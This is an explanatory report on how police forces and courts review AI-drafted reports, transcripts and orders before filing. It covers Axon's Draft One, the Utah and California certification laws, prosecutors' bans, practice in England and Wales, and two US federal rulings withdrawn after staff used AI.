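# Human review of machine-generated text and analysis before it enters police and court records

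## How machine output enters a police or court record

An official record is a document that the police or a court keep as the authoritative account of an event or decision, such as a filed police report, a signed witness statement, a certified transcript, or an order on a court's docket (its running list of filings and rulings). People used to write these documents from start to finish. Software now does part of this work by transcribing recorded speech, drafting narratives and orders, and linking faces and fingerprints to names. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that 326 police agencies were piloting one drafting tool made by Axon, the American body-camera company where most of the team works.

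Machine output can be wrong, so someone has to check it before others act on it. Police forces and courts have to decide who checks it, what the checker compares it with, and how to find out whether the check catches errors.

Most of the output is either a machine draft or an automated match. A machine draft is text that software writes for a person to edit and approve. An automated match is a result, such as a list of faces resembling the one in a photograph, that links a person, object or event to an existing record.

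### What the records are for

A police report records what an officer did, saw and heard at an incident, and it is generally the only written account. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that many people depend on it. Its contents influence whether someone is charged. Officers reread it before testifying, which may be years after the incident. Insurers use it to assess liability, investigators study it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct, and crime statistics draw on it.

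A witness statement is one person's account, usually written in the first person and signed by that person. Prosecutors use it to judge how strong a case is, and defence lawyers compare it with what the witness later tells the court. A court transcript is the word-for-word record of a hearing. Appeal judges rely on it because they do not normally hear the witnesses again, so if an answer is transcribed wrongly, they work from the wrong answer. A court order directs people to do something, and police officers, jail staff, banks and the parties act on its wording.

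At trial, a defence lawyer can expose errors in a police report by comparing it with the recording and questioning the officer about both. But most convictions in the United States rest on guilty pleas, where the two sides bargain over the case file and no one cross-examines the officer. The recording may also go unwatched. *Australian police trialling AI to analyse body-worn camera footage despite overseas failures* (The Week, 2024) reports that about 95% of the data from body-worn cameras is never reviewed. An error that the officer misses when reading the report can therefore stay in the file permanently.

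### From recording to filed report

Axon's public manual, the *Draft One User Guide* (2026), describes how officers use the company's drafting tool. The officer switches off the camera at the end of a call, and the audio uploads automatically to Axon Evidence, the company's storage service, where speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes after the recording stops, the officer can request a draft. He or she selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length, from around 200 words up to 800. Axon advertises in its product sheet, *Draft One*, that the recordings can include other officers' footage.

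Kulkarni and colleagues explain that Axon kept the answers about charge and arrest out of the drafting step so that the narrative would not state conclusions about the suspect. Instead, the answers determine whether Draft One will produce a draft. Unless an agency changes the default settings, it will not draft a report on a felony or an arrest. The log keeps each request, so an administrator can see when an officer is refused a draft and then changes the incident type to get one.

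The officer can then type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the narrative. Axon does not store this input; the log shows only that the officer supplied some. A sentence based on it may describe something that is not in the footage, and a reviewer then cannot tell whether the officer added the fact or the software made it up.

A language model, software that produces text by predicting likely words, writes the draft from the transcript and the added details. It does not process the video, as EFF, the American digital-rights group, stressed in July 2025. Where the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the model leaves a bracketed placeholder marked INSERT. Kulkarni and colleagues present the placeholders as an incentive to read closely, because the officer cannot proceed without editing every one. EFF objects that officers can quickly delete them. They can both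 be right, because the software blocks a report that still contains a placeholder but cannot check whether the officer has replaced it with a true fact.

The officer edits the draft with the transcript and recording available beside it. Agencies can require changes to between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words counts towards the total. Some agencies also have the software insert deliberate errors in drafts. Axon describes no control that requires the officer to play the recording. People in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts, but they cannot view footage until an administrator grants permission.

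To finish, the officer types his or her name under a statement. In Axon's standard wording, which agencies can change, the officer vouches that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This means the officer vouches for the report against memory, not against the recording. However, an officer can copy up to half of the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for a signature.

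In agencies that use Axon's own records software, the report then goes to a supervisor. In other agencies, the officer pastes the text into the department's existing records system, where it goes through whatever approval the department normally requires. Phoenix, Arizona, began a pilot with a similar sequence in October 2026. The officer corrects the draft and signs an attestation before the report can enter the records system, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio to write* (2026).

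| Step | Who reads the text | Who plays the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Upload and transcription | Nobody | Nobody |
| Choosing recordings, adding details | The officer may open the transcript | The officer may, in a small player |
| Drafting | Nobody | Nobody |
| Editing | The officer | The officer, by choice and with permission |
| Sign-off | The officer, once more | The officer, by choice and with permission |
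| Supervisor approval | The supervisor | Axon describes no step that requires it |

Other products use different material. Code Four, which police in Heber City, Utah, have tested, also analyses the video, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into*. Truleo's Field Notes asks the officer for facts such as the names and birth dates of children in a domestic call. The company's chief executive told the COPS Office, the community-policing arm of the US Justice Department, that officers must review the report, fill in what is missing and sign it. Some tools work only from typed facts or a spoken interview with the officer, so unless a camera was also running, a later reviewer can compare the report only with the officer's memory.

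Where courts use the same technology, the original material for a transcript is the audio of the hearing. For an order, it is the case file and the law the order cites, and a reviewer has to open those documents to check a machine-drafted order.

### Four ways errors arise

Transcription software can get spoken words wrong, such as writing "fifty" when a witness gives a house number as fifteen. Kulkarni and colleagues name vehicle noise, other people talking and police radio chatter among the causes. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025) ran police footage from Rochester, New York, through Whisper, an openly available speech recogniser. It did well on routine traffic stops, but its transcripts of chaotic scenes repeated phrases or lacked key details. Axon may use different speech software for Draft One, but the Boulder Police Department in Colorado,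 a Draft One customer, warns of similar conditions, including chaotic incidents, several people speaking at once, unsupported languages and extended interviews. Its list also includes serious crimes, where mistakes do the most harm.

In a wrong-speaker error, the transcript gets the words right but credits them to the wrong person. Srbinovska and colleagues found that their software began to confuse or switch speakers in longer recordings, for example those over 30 minutes. It captured the officer's voice more reliably than the civilian's because the officer wears the microphone. In the best-known example, a Disney film was playing in the background of a Heber City recording, and the draft described an officer turning into a frog. Sims calls this a hallucination, but the words came from the recording, and the software apparently treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident. The officer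 caught that error, but a suspect's admission credited to a bystander would be much harder to notice.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is plausible content that the source does not support. A research project at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the input stated that the victim did not go to a medical facility but gave no reason. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the report stated that the victim refused transport. Axon advertises that it has turned "creativity" off in Draft One, so that every draft reflects only the evidence and the officer's narration. That setting presumably reduces randomness in the wording, but a model can still draw the same unsupported inference every time, such as that a victim who did not go to a medical facility refused to go.

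The last type is omission of what someone saw but nobody said. If an officer notices a bruise on a woman's arm but no one mentions it, the draft will leave it out. Axon concedes that a narrative built from the transcript "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud", and it advises officers to describe aloud what they observe. Doing so helps make the draft more complete but also makes it harder to check. If the officer announces that a man is reaching for his waistband, the audio proves only that the officer said so, and a reviewer has to watch the video to learn whether the man did.

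Reviewers often cannot tell from a finished draft which type of error it contains. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. In the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman said that there were no threats. The transcript may have lost a "no", or the language model may have reversed the meaning of the sentence. Either error calls for a source check, which compares the document with the recording, transcript or other original material. The choice of original matters because, if the transcript lost the "no", checking the draft against the transcript would not have caught the error.

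The threat sentence is also a material error, meaning a false statement or omission that could change a decision in the case. Here, it could change the prosecutor's charging decision. A misspelt street name usually could not affect a decision, so counting both kinds of error together is misleading.

### Levels of review

At the bottom of the scale there is no review: an automatic transcript goes into the case file just as the software produced it.

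The next level is the author check, in which the person named as the document's author reads and corrects it. Unlike later reviewers, this person was there, but he or she is also busy and prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, described to a police conference how this could develop. An officer may compare the first few drafts with notes and recordings, find them accurate, and after dozens more stop reading closely. An officer who reads the draft before writing anything down also has no record of what he or she remembered without it.

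Certification adds a signed statement that the author has reviewed the document and vouches for it. Some US states now require this by law. The signature makes a named person answerable for the document, since, as Atstupenas put it, "The software does not testify." It also makes the text more accurate only if officers check more carefully because they may have to answer for it. A reader can't tell from the signature whether the officer signed after a careful comparison with the footage or after a quick skim.

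Supervisor approval adds another reader, usually a sergeant, who often has not seen the recording. This reader can spot a missing element of the offence, a contradiction between two paragraphs or a leftover placeholder. But nothing in the report would reveal a false sentence that fits the rest of the story, such as "The victim refused transport."

Independent review is done by someone outside the author's chain of command, or by a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion. It is most useful when the reviewer also checks the work against its source. An outsider who reads only the text is no better placed than the author's sergeant to spot a sentence the recording doesn't support. Authors can check the source themselves by replaying the whole recording, but that review is not independent. A full check also takes time, because somebody has to sit through the footage.

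In an outside audit, auditors from another body compare a sample of filed reports with their sources. This is too late to keep errors out of the sampled reports, but it can show how common errors are. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, Boulder's police tried a monthly comparison of AI-generated reports with video footage, and Oklahoma City's police compared AI-generated reports with reports that officers had written themselves. These were not outside audits if the departments ran them themselves. Oklahoma City's method also does not establish which report is right when two differ.

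An auditor needs an audit trail, a stored log of who used the software, on what source, and what changed. Axon logs each request for a draft, the recordings used to produce it, and the signed statement. It does not save each edit the officer makes, and it keeps the original draft only if the agency turns that setting on.

None of these levels has a known detection rate, which is the share of the errors in a document that a reviewer finds. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many errors the document contains, so researchers use seeded errors, which are mistakes they add on purpose.

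### Why a match needs a different check

The levels above suit machine drafts because a reviewer can check a draft's claims. If the draft includes a woman's description of threats, the reviewer can find that part of the recording and listen to it. It is usually clear whether the draft is accurate, and two reviewers will mostly agree.

To check an automated match, a reviewer has to repeat the comparison. Face-recognition software takes a photograph of an unknown person and returns the most similar faces from a database, and fingerprint software does the same with a mark from a crime scene. Neither the photograph nor the mark contains the person's name, so the reviewer cannot look up the answer and must judge whether the two images come from the same person. This judgement takes skill and can itself be wrong. Because the software selects candidates for their similarity, even a wrong one will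 tend to look right. A reviewer who already knows which candidate the software ranked first, or what a colleague concluded, is no longer judging from the images alone.

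## What police rules require before a report is filed

Rules on machine-drafted police reports vary across the United States. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a guide for police leaders from the research organisation CNA, explains that federal rules on AI remain largely voluntary. State legislatures, police departments and prosecutors have therefore made their own. In an October 2026 overview, Police1 named two state statutes on machine-drafted reports, Utah's SB 180 and California's SB 524. Both require the author to check and certify the report, but neither requires a check against the source or a second reader, so an officer can file a report without playing the recording or having anyone else read the text.

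### The Utah and California statutes

Utah acted first with SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI, meaning software that creates content such as text or images. The policy must list the tools employees may use and the tasks they may use them for. If generative AI produced any part of a report or other police record, the record must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. The legislature set aside no money for these requirements.

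California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, also requires a signature and a notice that names every AI program the officer used. Unlike Utah, California also makes agencies keep records that an outsider could later use to trace an error to its source.

| Question | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
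|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the report? | Its author | The officer or other agency member who prepared it |
| Against what source? | Not specified | Not specified |
| What does that person certify? | Having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Having reviewed the contents, and that the facts are true and correct |
| What must the agency keep? | Nothing beyond the report itself | The first machine draft and an audit trail, for as long as it keeps the report |
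| What if nobody did the review? | The head of the agency may discipline the employee for breaking its policy | The statute sets no penalty |

A Utah officer certifies that they reviewed the report, so the certification is still true if they read carefully but missed an error. A California officer also vouches for the facts, so an officer who misses an error signs a false statement. That may make California officers more careful, but the statute does not tell them how to check the draft. In either state, an officer who compared the draft only with memory could sign the certification honestly.

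California does not require the person who signs a report to have been at the scene. The law applies to any member of the agency who prepares a report. A colleague who was not there and prepares the report from the audio has no memory of the incident, so they can check the report only against the recording. The statute has no separate rule for this situation.

Utah's law requires agencies to include the certification in their policies, so an officer who skips the review can be disciplined for breaking policy. But Utah agencies do not have to keep a log or a draft, so a supervisor who suspects that an officer signed without reading the report may have no evidence except the error itself. Other laws may punish an officer who knowingly signs a false statement, but those laws would not cover an officer who skimmed the report and believed it.

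The two laws also cover different documents. Utah's applies to any police record that generative AI helped to produce, which would include a witness statement. California's covers software that drafts report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It is unclear whether typing notes into a chatbot and pasting the answer into a report would count. Neither law sets out a check for automated matches. The European Union has adopted a two-person rule for some of these matches.

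### What California's records can reveal

The requirement to keep the original draft is the most useful part of SB 524 for anyone who wants to know whether human review works. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said at a panel discussion that the company did not store original drafts. This was "by design", he said, because Axon did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who may have to hand such documents to the defence. A California agency that uses Draft One now has to turn on the optional setting that keeps the draft, or save it another way.

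The Australian test draft said that a person had "previously made threats". If an auditor found that claim in both the first draft and the filed report, the software would have introduced it and the officer would have failed to remove it. If the claim were only in the filed report, the officer would be the more likely source. An auditor who also had the recordings could count the errors in a sample of first drafts and see how many the officers removed before filing, which would give a rough detection rate for the author check.

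The law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, which it defines as the initial text produced solely by AI. If an officer adds details and requests a second draft, that draft may contain a new fabrication. Because only the first draft is on file, the false sentence would look like the officer's own work. The audit trail must identify who used the software and any footage it drew on, but the section does not require the agency to keep that footage as long as the report. Once the footage is gone, an auditor can see that the first draft and the final report differ but cannot tell which is right.

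The enacted California law also does not require the audit trail to record edits, such as a sergeant rewriting a sentence before approving the report. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed a report. That requirement was gone by the summer of 2025, although Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* reported that departments must record who edited the report.

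Felix and colleagues' summary of Utah law could also mislead readers. They write that the state requires data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) and stronger vendor accountability before an agency can acquire AI, and they attribute these duties to the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. SB 180 contains neither requirement, nor does it require departments to test a product before buying it.

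California legislators knew that officers might not read AI-generated reports closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill, warned of automation bias. It also cited a health worker's testimony that an AI tool for medical notes had described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone who had not heard the conversation would have had little reason to doubt the note.

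The bill mainly required disclosure, a signature and record-keeping, which make it easier to trace an error after filing than to catch it before. This focus is perhaps unsurprising, since the sponsor was the California Public Defenders Association, whose members see these reports once a case has begun. The state's police chiefs and an association representing officers opposed the bill. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote it, argued that products already had most of the features he wanted, including the notice and the audit trail. After the governor signed the bill, Arreguín said that hallucinations happen at "significant rates", according to his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. The law does not require anyone to measure that rate. Vendors may use police data to improve accuracy, but they don't have to tell agencies how many errors they find.

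### State bills in 2026

In December 2025, EFF expected many more states to follow Utah and California in 2026, but the bills that legislators introduced made little progress.

The most detailed proposal, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, would have amended the state's own law to make each agency post its AI policy online and review it every year. For each tool, the policy would have listed the available safeguards, such as a minimum amount of editing, deliberately inserted errors or limits on the types of crime, and stated whether the agency required each one, left it unused or let employees bypass it. Residents could then have found out whether their police had turned off safeguards that vendors advertise.

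SB 205 would not have added a source check, and it described the inserted errors as "obvious". Removing an obvious error shows that an officer looked at the page, but plausible errors, such as a reversed answer about threats, are much harder to spot. The bill also stated that an agency's failure to comply would not bar the use of the resulting evidence, which would have left discipline as the main sanction. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists 28 senators in favour and none against. The House killed the bill on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

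Virginia considered broader disclosure. LegiList's *HB 1294* (2026) would require police to state in the report whether they had used certain AI tools anywhere in a criminal investigation, and prosecutors would receive that report after an arrest. Depending on how the bill defines those tools, this could cover automated matches as well as machine drafts. The bill has not advanced since it was introduced in February. A companion proposal, LegiList's *HB 1170* (2026), would have had a state agency write a model AI policy for police, but it failed the same month.

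### How departments apply the California law

SB 524 leaves the method of review open, so departments can set a stricter one. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department did not do so in its first guidance, a December 2025 newsletter titled *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The newsletter summarised the law almost clause by clause and reminded staff that they are responsible for whatever they file. It told them to put the AI notice on every page, although the enacted text also allows it in the body of the report. It did not tell deputies to replay footage or ask a colleague to read the draft. The department expected to add to its policy manual or issue a field directive later.

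SB 524 requires every California agency to have an AI policy, even if it uses no AI. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued on 31 December, met this requirement by stating that the department authorised no generative AI program for writing police reports. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), issued on 11 June, extended the ban to search warrants and all other official documents.

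The June order's two main reasons are that AI responses are not always accurate or truthful, and that information an officer enters may later appear in answers to other users, which could expose victims and witnesses. The second concern applies mainly to public chatbots, because a company can promise a police department not to train on its data, and SB 524 also restricts what vendors do with that data. But the San Diego order also names Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant many office workers already have on their computers, and states that officers with permission from the city still need permission from the department.

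A ban on machine drafts removes the need to review them only if officers obey it. The San Diego orders do not explain how a sergeant would recognise a paragraph that an officer had pasted from a chatbot. They also let officers keep using technology that contains AI if the city has approved it under its surveillance ordinance, so the ban on drafts does not settle how anyone should check an automated match.

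Felix and colleagues advise departments that do adopt drafting software to strengthen training, supervisory review and record-keeping, which is more than SB 524 requires. A department that follows this advice still has to decide whether the supervisor will watch the footage.

### Prosecutors who refuse machine drafts

Police depend on prosecutors to bring charges, so a prosecutor who rejects machine drafts can stop police from using them without new legislation. Police1 reported that Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told chiefs to expect this. He advised them to meet their prosecutors before buying the software.

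In a September 2024 memo, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, told Seattle-area police chiefs that his office would not accept any report narrative produced with AI assistance. GeekWire obtained the memo through a public records request. Clark objected to ChatGPT and similar public tools because officers could not use them without breaching the confidentiality rules for criminal justice data. He accepted that Draft One met those rules but still refused narratives drafted with it.

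Clark's main concern was that officers would sign reports containing errors they had not noticed. His office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Clark thought an officer reviewing a lot of material on a deadline could easily miss such a mistake. The officer would then testify that the report was accurate, and the defence would prove otherwise. If the officer blamed the software, no draft would exist to confirm it. Prosecutors must tell the defence about evidence that damages a police witness's credibility, so they might have to disclose the error in the officer's later cases.

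Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that an officer has to edit, review and approve every report. This does not address Clark's objection, because he had assumed that an officer would review the report and expected the officer to miss errors. Neither side said what share of errors officers catch. Clark's one example shows that such an error can occur, but not how often. He also complained that Axon tracked neither its error rate nor the number of errors officers corrected, so the company's assurance was as hard to test as his claim.

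Part of the objection has since become easier to meet. If a department keeps the first draft, as California requires, an officer can prove that the software put the absent colleague in the report. But the officer would still have signed the report, and the false sentence would still have reached the prosecutor. Clark's rule also works only if his office knows which reports involved AI. EFF points out that people outside a police department have great difficulty finding this out when the software erases the draft.

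Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a similar restriction in 2026, when Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin declared a statewide moratorium on using AI to draft, author or narrate criminal reports. The State Police and the police chiefs' association supported it. Government Technology's *Connecticut Pauses AI Use to Create ‘Criminal Reports’* attributes the decision partly to concern among the state's public defenders. The president of the chiefs' association believed that fewer than five departments had explored the software. One of them, New Haven, was testing Draft One on low-priority calls that involved no arrest.

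Griffin objected to the errors, but he also argued that a police report rests on what an officer hears, sees and smells, and sometimes on the officer's fear. He said that with current technology, officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard". Better speech recognition would not overcome this objection, because it would still miss what nobody says aloud. The objection is strongest where officers add little to the draft before signing.

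He also warned that someone could go to prison because the system attributed another person's words to them, according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State's Attorney's Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation, AI* (2026). An author check may catch this error if the officer remembers who spoke, but otherwise only the recording can show who did.

Captain Ryan Maynard of the State Police, which has an option to buy Draft One under a larger contract with Axon, was more confident. He told reporters that the software uses only the camera's audio and therefore "is not going to fill in gaps". But the same restriction did not prevent the false sentence about threats in the Australian test. Maynard also said that officers can add information at several stages and must attest to their review before uploading the report.

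The public defenders' bill would have required officers to sign and attest to every page and police to keep all drafts, not only the first. Keeping all drafts would have closed the gap that California leaves when an officer requests a second draft. The moratorium made the bill moot, and no proposal on AI-generated reports moved forward in 2026. Griffin said the state's police training council would study the subject and consider a policy.

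### England and Wales

In England and Wales, each force has its own AI policy, but national bodies have begun to intervene when they think forces are adopting AI too quickly. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several forces had started using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, said he had stepped in to stop the rollout in some cases. He did so after AI tools had produced false output in police work, including a case where Copilot supplied false information about a football fixture for an intelligence dossier.

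Murray wants such technology to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. That standard is hard to apply to software without deciding what to count. If each sentence in a machine-drafted statement has a 99% chance of being correct and errors occur independently, a 50-sentence statement has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A usable standard would have to limit the number of errors per statement, separate material errors from trivial ones, and specify whether to count them before or after the officer's review.

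Murray said that all forces had a good policy on Copilot and that each would tell staff to "Check everything that it produces". That instruction is broader than the American certifications, but he did not say what staff should check the output against. Staff can check a summary against the original document. To check a claim about a football match, they would have to find an independent source, which asking the same assistant again would not provide.

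In October 2026, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), warned the national body for police chiefs in a letter that officers using AI could commit misconduct without realising it. The IOPC's director general, Rachel Watson, said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy. She also asked for training in how to use AI at work, since a general awareness course would not be enough. The IOPC was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and it knew of others that forces were handling or had completed themselves. Gross misconduct can lead to dismissal.

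An English officer who misuses AI may face a heavier sanction than the Utah and California statutes set out. But the allegations the IOPC described concern officers who used AI in ways their force did not permit. Watson's warning did not address officers who use an approved tool but barely read its output. If forces punish only unauthorised use, officers may not learn how to check the output of approved tools.

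The government also plans to use AI to write the summaries that police prepare for disclosure, the process by which the prosecution gives the defence relevant material that it does not intend to use itself. Officers currently review and summarise every file that could be relevant. In July 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that it would legislate to let AI help review this material. PoliceAI will pilot tools that generate the summaries, with a view to extending them to all forces in 2027.

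The volume of material is the main argument for the change. The Home Office puts the average fraud case at more than 4 million documents, which no team of officers can read closely. People also make mistakes when they summarise thousands of files by hand, so it is fair to compare machine summaries with those written by tired officers.

A false or incomplete summary is harder to catch than a false police report. If software describes a long exchange of messages as an argument about money and leaves out a line that places the suspect in another town, that omission would be a material error, but the defence may never ask to see the messages. The officer who approves the summary was not part of the conversation, so he or she cannot check it from memory. The officer can check it reliably only by reading the messages, and doing that for every file would use up the time the software was meant to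 save. Officers could instead read a random sample of files in full and compare them with their summaries.

The Home Office announcement does not specify full or sample checks, or who must approve a summary. Murray said PoliceAI would make sure forces have rigorously tested tools and national standards. The government has agreed to set up a forum of police, judges, prosecutors and officials to oversee disclosure technology. The listed members do not include defence lawyers, who have the most reason to look for omissions in a summary.

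## What courts require before machine output is filed or relied on

Courts deal with machine output in documents they issue, mainly transcripts and orders, and in evidence the parties bring. A court, like a police department, can check its own documents before filing them. When a party offers software output as evidence, the judge has to decide whether the jury should see it.

### Transcripts

A certified transcript is a written record of a hearing with a signed statement from a named person that the text is correct. In the US federal courts, section 753 of Title 28 of the US Code makes the court reporter, or someone else the court designates, responsible for certifying transcripts. It allows hearings to be recorded by shorthand, mechanical methods, sound recording or any other method that the judiciary's regulations and the judge permit, which could include speech recognition. Courts presume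 that a transcript certified by that person is correct unless someone shows otherwise.

The usual federal certificate states that the transcript is correct according to the record of the proceedings, meaning the reporter's notes or the recording. Axon's standard statement for police officers refers instead to the officer's recollection. A transcriber who was not in the courtroom has no memory of the proceedings to check the transcript against.

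The statute does not specify how the certifier must check the text. This hardly mattered before speech recognition, because someone who types a transcript from a recording has to listen to all of it. If software produces the text, the same person can read it through, fix apparent errors and sign without playing the audio. A certifier who did this would catch a garbled sentence but miss "I did see him" where the witness said "I didn't see him", because both read well. A court that adopts speech recognition therefore has to decide whether the certifier must listen to the recording while reading.

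Courtrooms are easier for the software than roadsides because many of them record the judge, the witness and the lawyers through separate microphones, which helps it tell speakers apart. But hearings can last for hours, and Srbinovska and colleagues saw their software confuse speakers in long recordings.

Federal law also requires the certifier to file the original notes or recordings with the court's clerk, who keeps them for at least ten years. California's police statute, by contrast, does not require agencies to keep footage for as long as the report. If the two sides in an appeal disagree about what a witness said, the trial court settles the question and corrects the record. After a deposition, which is a sworn interview that lawyers conduct before trial, the witness has 30 days to read the transcript and list any changes if the witness or a party asks in time. The changes go in an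 attachment and the original answer stays, because a witness may want to improve an answer as well as correct it.

The federal appeals court for the western states uses software to turn handwritten filings into readable text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. People without lawyers brought 49% of that court's appeals last year, and many of them write by hand. If the software drops a "not" from a prisoner's account, a judge who reads only the typed version will misunderstand the claim. A clerk can find that error only by comparing the typed version with the handwritten page.

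### Two federal rulings that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false material after members of their staff had used AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask what had happened.

On 30 June 2025, an opinion from the office of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey appeared on the docket in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. Bloomberg Law reported that it contained case quotations that did not exist. In his reply to Grassley's questions, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Both his office and the intern's law school prohibited this, but Neals had told his staff the rule without putting it in writing.

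Draft opinions in Neals's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but this early draft had not been through them. Neals attributed its release to human error but did not identify who put it on the docket. It had been there for about three weeks when a defence lawyer wrote on 22 July to point out mistakes in it. Neals then removed it from public view. In a footnote to the final opinion, the court acknowledged that it had issued a preliminary draft by mistake.

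In the other ruling, on 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that holds a situation in place until a judge can consider it fully. It stopped the state from enforcing a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, News From The States reported. According to Bloomberg Law, the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case.

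Wingate (2025) told the judiciary's administrators that a law clerk, who researches and writes for a judge, had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket. The administrators passed his answers to Grassley. As in New Jersey, someone had posted an early draft of the order without final review. The defendants asked the court to correct the order, and a new one replaced it on 23 July.

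Wingate first called the mistakes clerical. He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, and that neither his core legal reasoning nor his decision was at fault. If he is right, the errors were not material, but the defendants would have found that hard to test because the written order was their only source for his reasoning.

Both judges wrote that the text was "a draft that should have never been docketed". The Senate Judiciary Committee's written introduction to a floor speech by Grassley, however, described them as rulings that court staff drafted with AI and "that the judges approved". The two accounts call for different remedies. If a judge approved a draft without checking it, the judge has to read drafts more carefully. If staff posted a draft that the judge had never approved, the court needs a way to stop unapproved drafts from reaching the docket,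 and neither judge described one.

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and reported that he had strengthened his multi-level review, but he gave no details. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it goes to him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

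The printouts make it much easier to check the legal sources, because a reader can look for the quoted words in the case itself. Software that only confirms that a case exists would miss a false quotation from a real one. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Campos of San Diego told a Stanford conference about a lawyer whose AI tool had cited real cases but invented quotations from them. A federal appeals court reprimanded the lawyer, threw out the result and appointed a new lawyer for the defendant.

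However, printed cases would not have exposed the unrelated parties and allegations in Wingate's order. The second clerk has to read the complaint and the other filings to find those, and Wingate did not mention attaching them. The second clerk's review is also not fully independent, because the clerk works for the same judge and reads a colleague's finished draft.

Other judges and law professors criticized Neals's ban and said courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). His own case partly supports their view, since a ban was already in force when the intern used ChatGPT. Putting the rule in writing makes it harder for staff to claim ignorance, but it does not reveal secret use. Wingate's second reader checks every draft, whether or not the first clerk admits to using AI.

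### What judicial guidance asks for

Neither judge had national guidance on AI when the errors occurred. The federal judiciary circulated its interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. It did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance recommends that users review and independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them and those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the work. It also cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and advises extreme caution with novel legal questions.

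The Administrative Office calls these "suggestions" and does not explain in its summary what independent verification involves. Reading the cited case plainly counts, but a busy clerk might wrongly think that asking a second chatbot whether the quotation is real is also enough.

InternetUA reported in September 2026 that the judiciary's 24-member AI task force had prepared 30 recommendations and might present more work within the next year. AI misuse was among the main topics when judicial leaders met that month (Overley, 2026, *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*).

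In a Northwestern University survey reported in Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used AI in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used it daily or weekly. Judges who responded may be more interested in AI than those who did not. Campos said that a similar survey of 135 San Diego judges had a response rate of only 10% to 12%, and that most were unwilling to discuss the subject.

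Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the Northwestern study, sometimes decides a case in an area of law he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling. Deciding first makes the draft less likely to influence the outcome. He would also notice if the draft argued for the wrong side. But he could easily miss a false quotation that supports his decision unless he checked the cited case.

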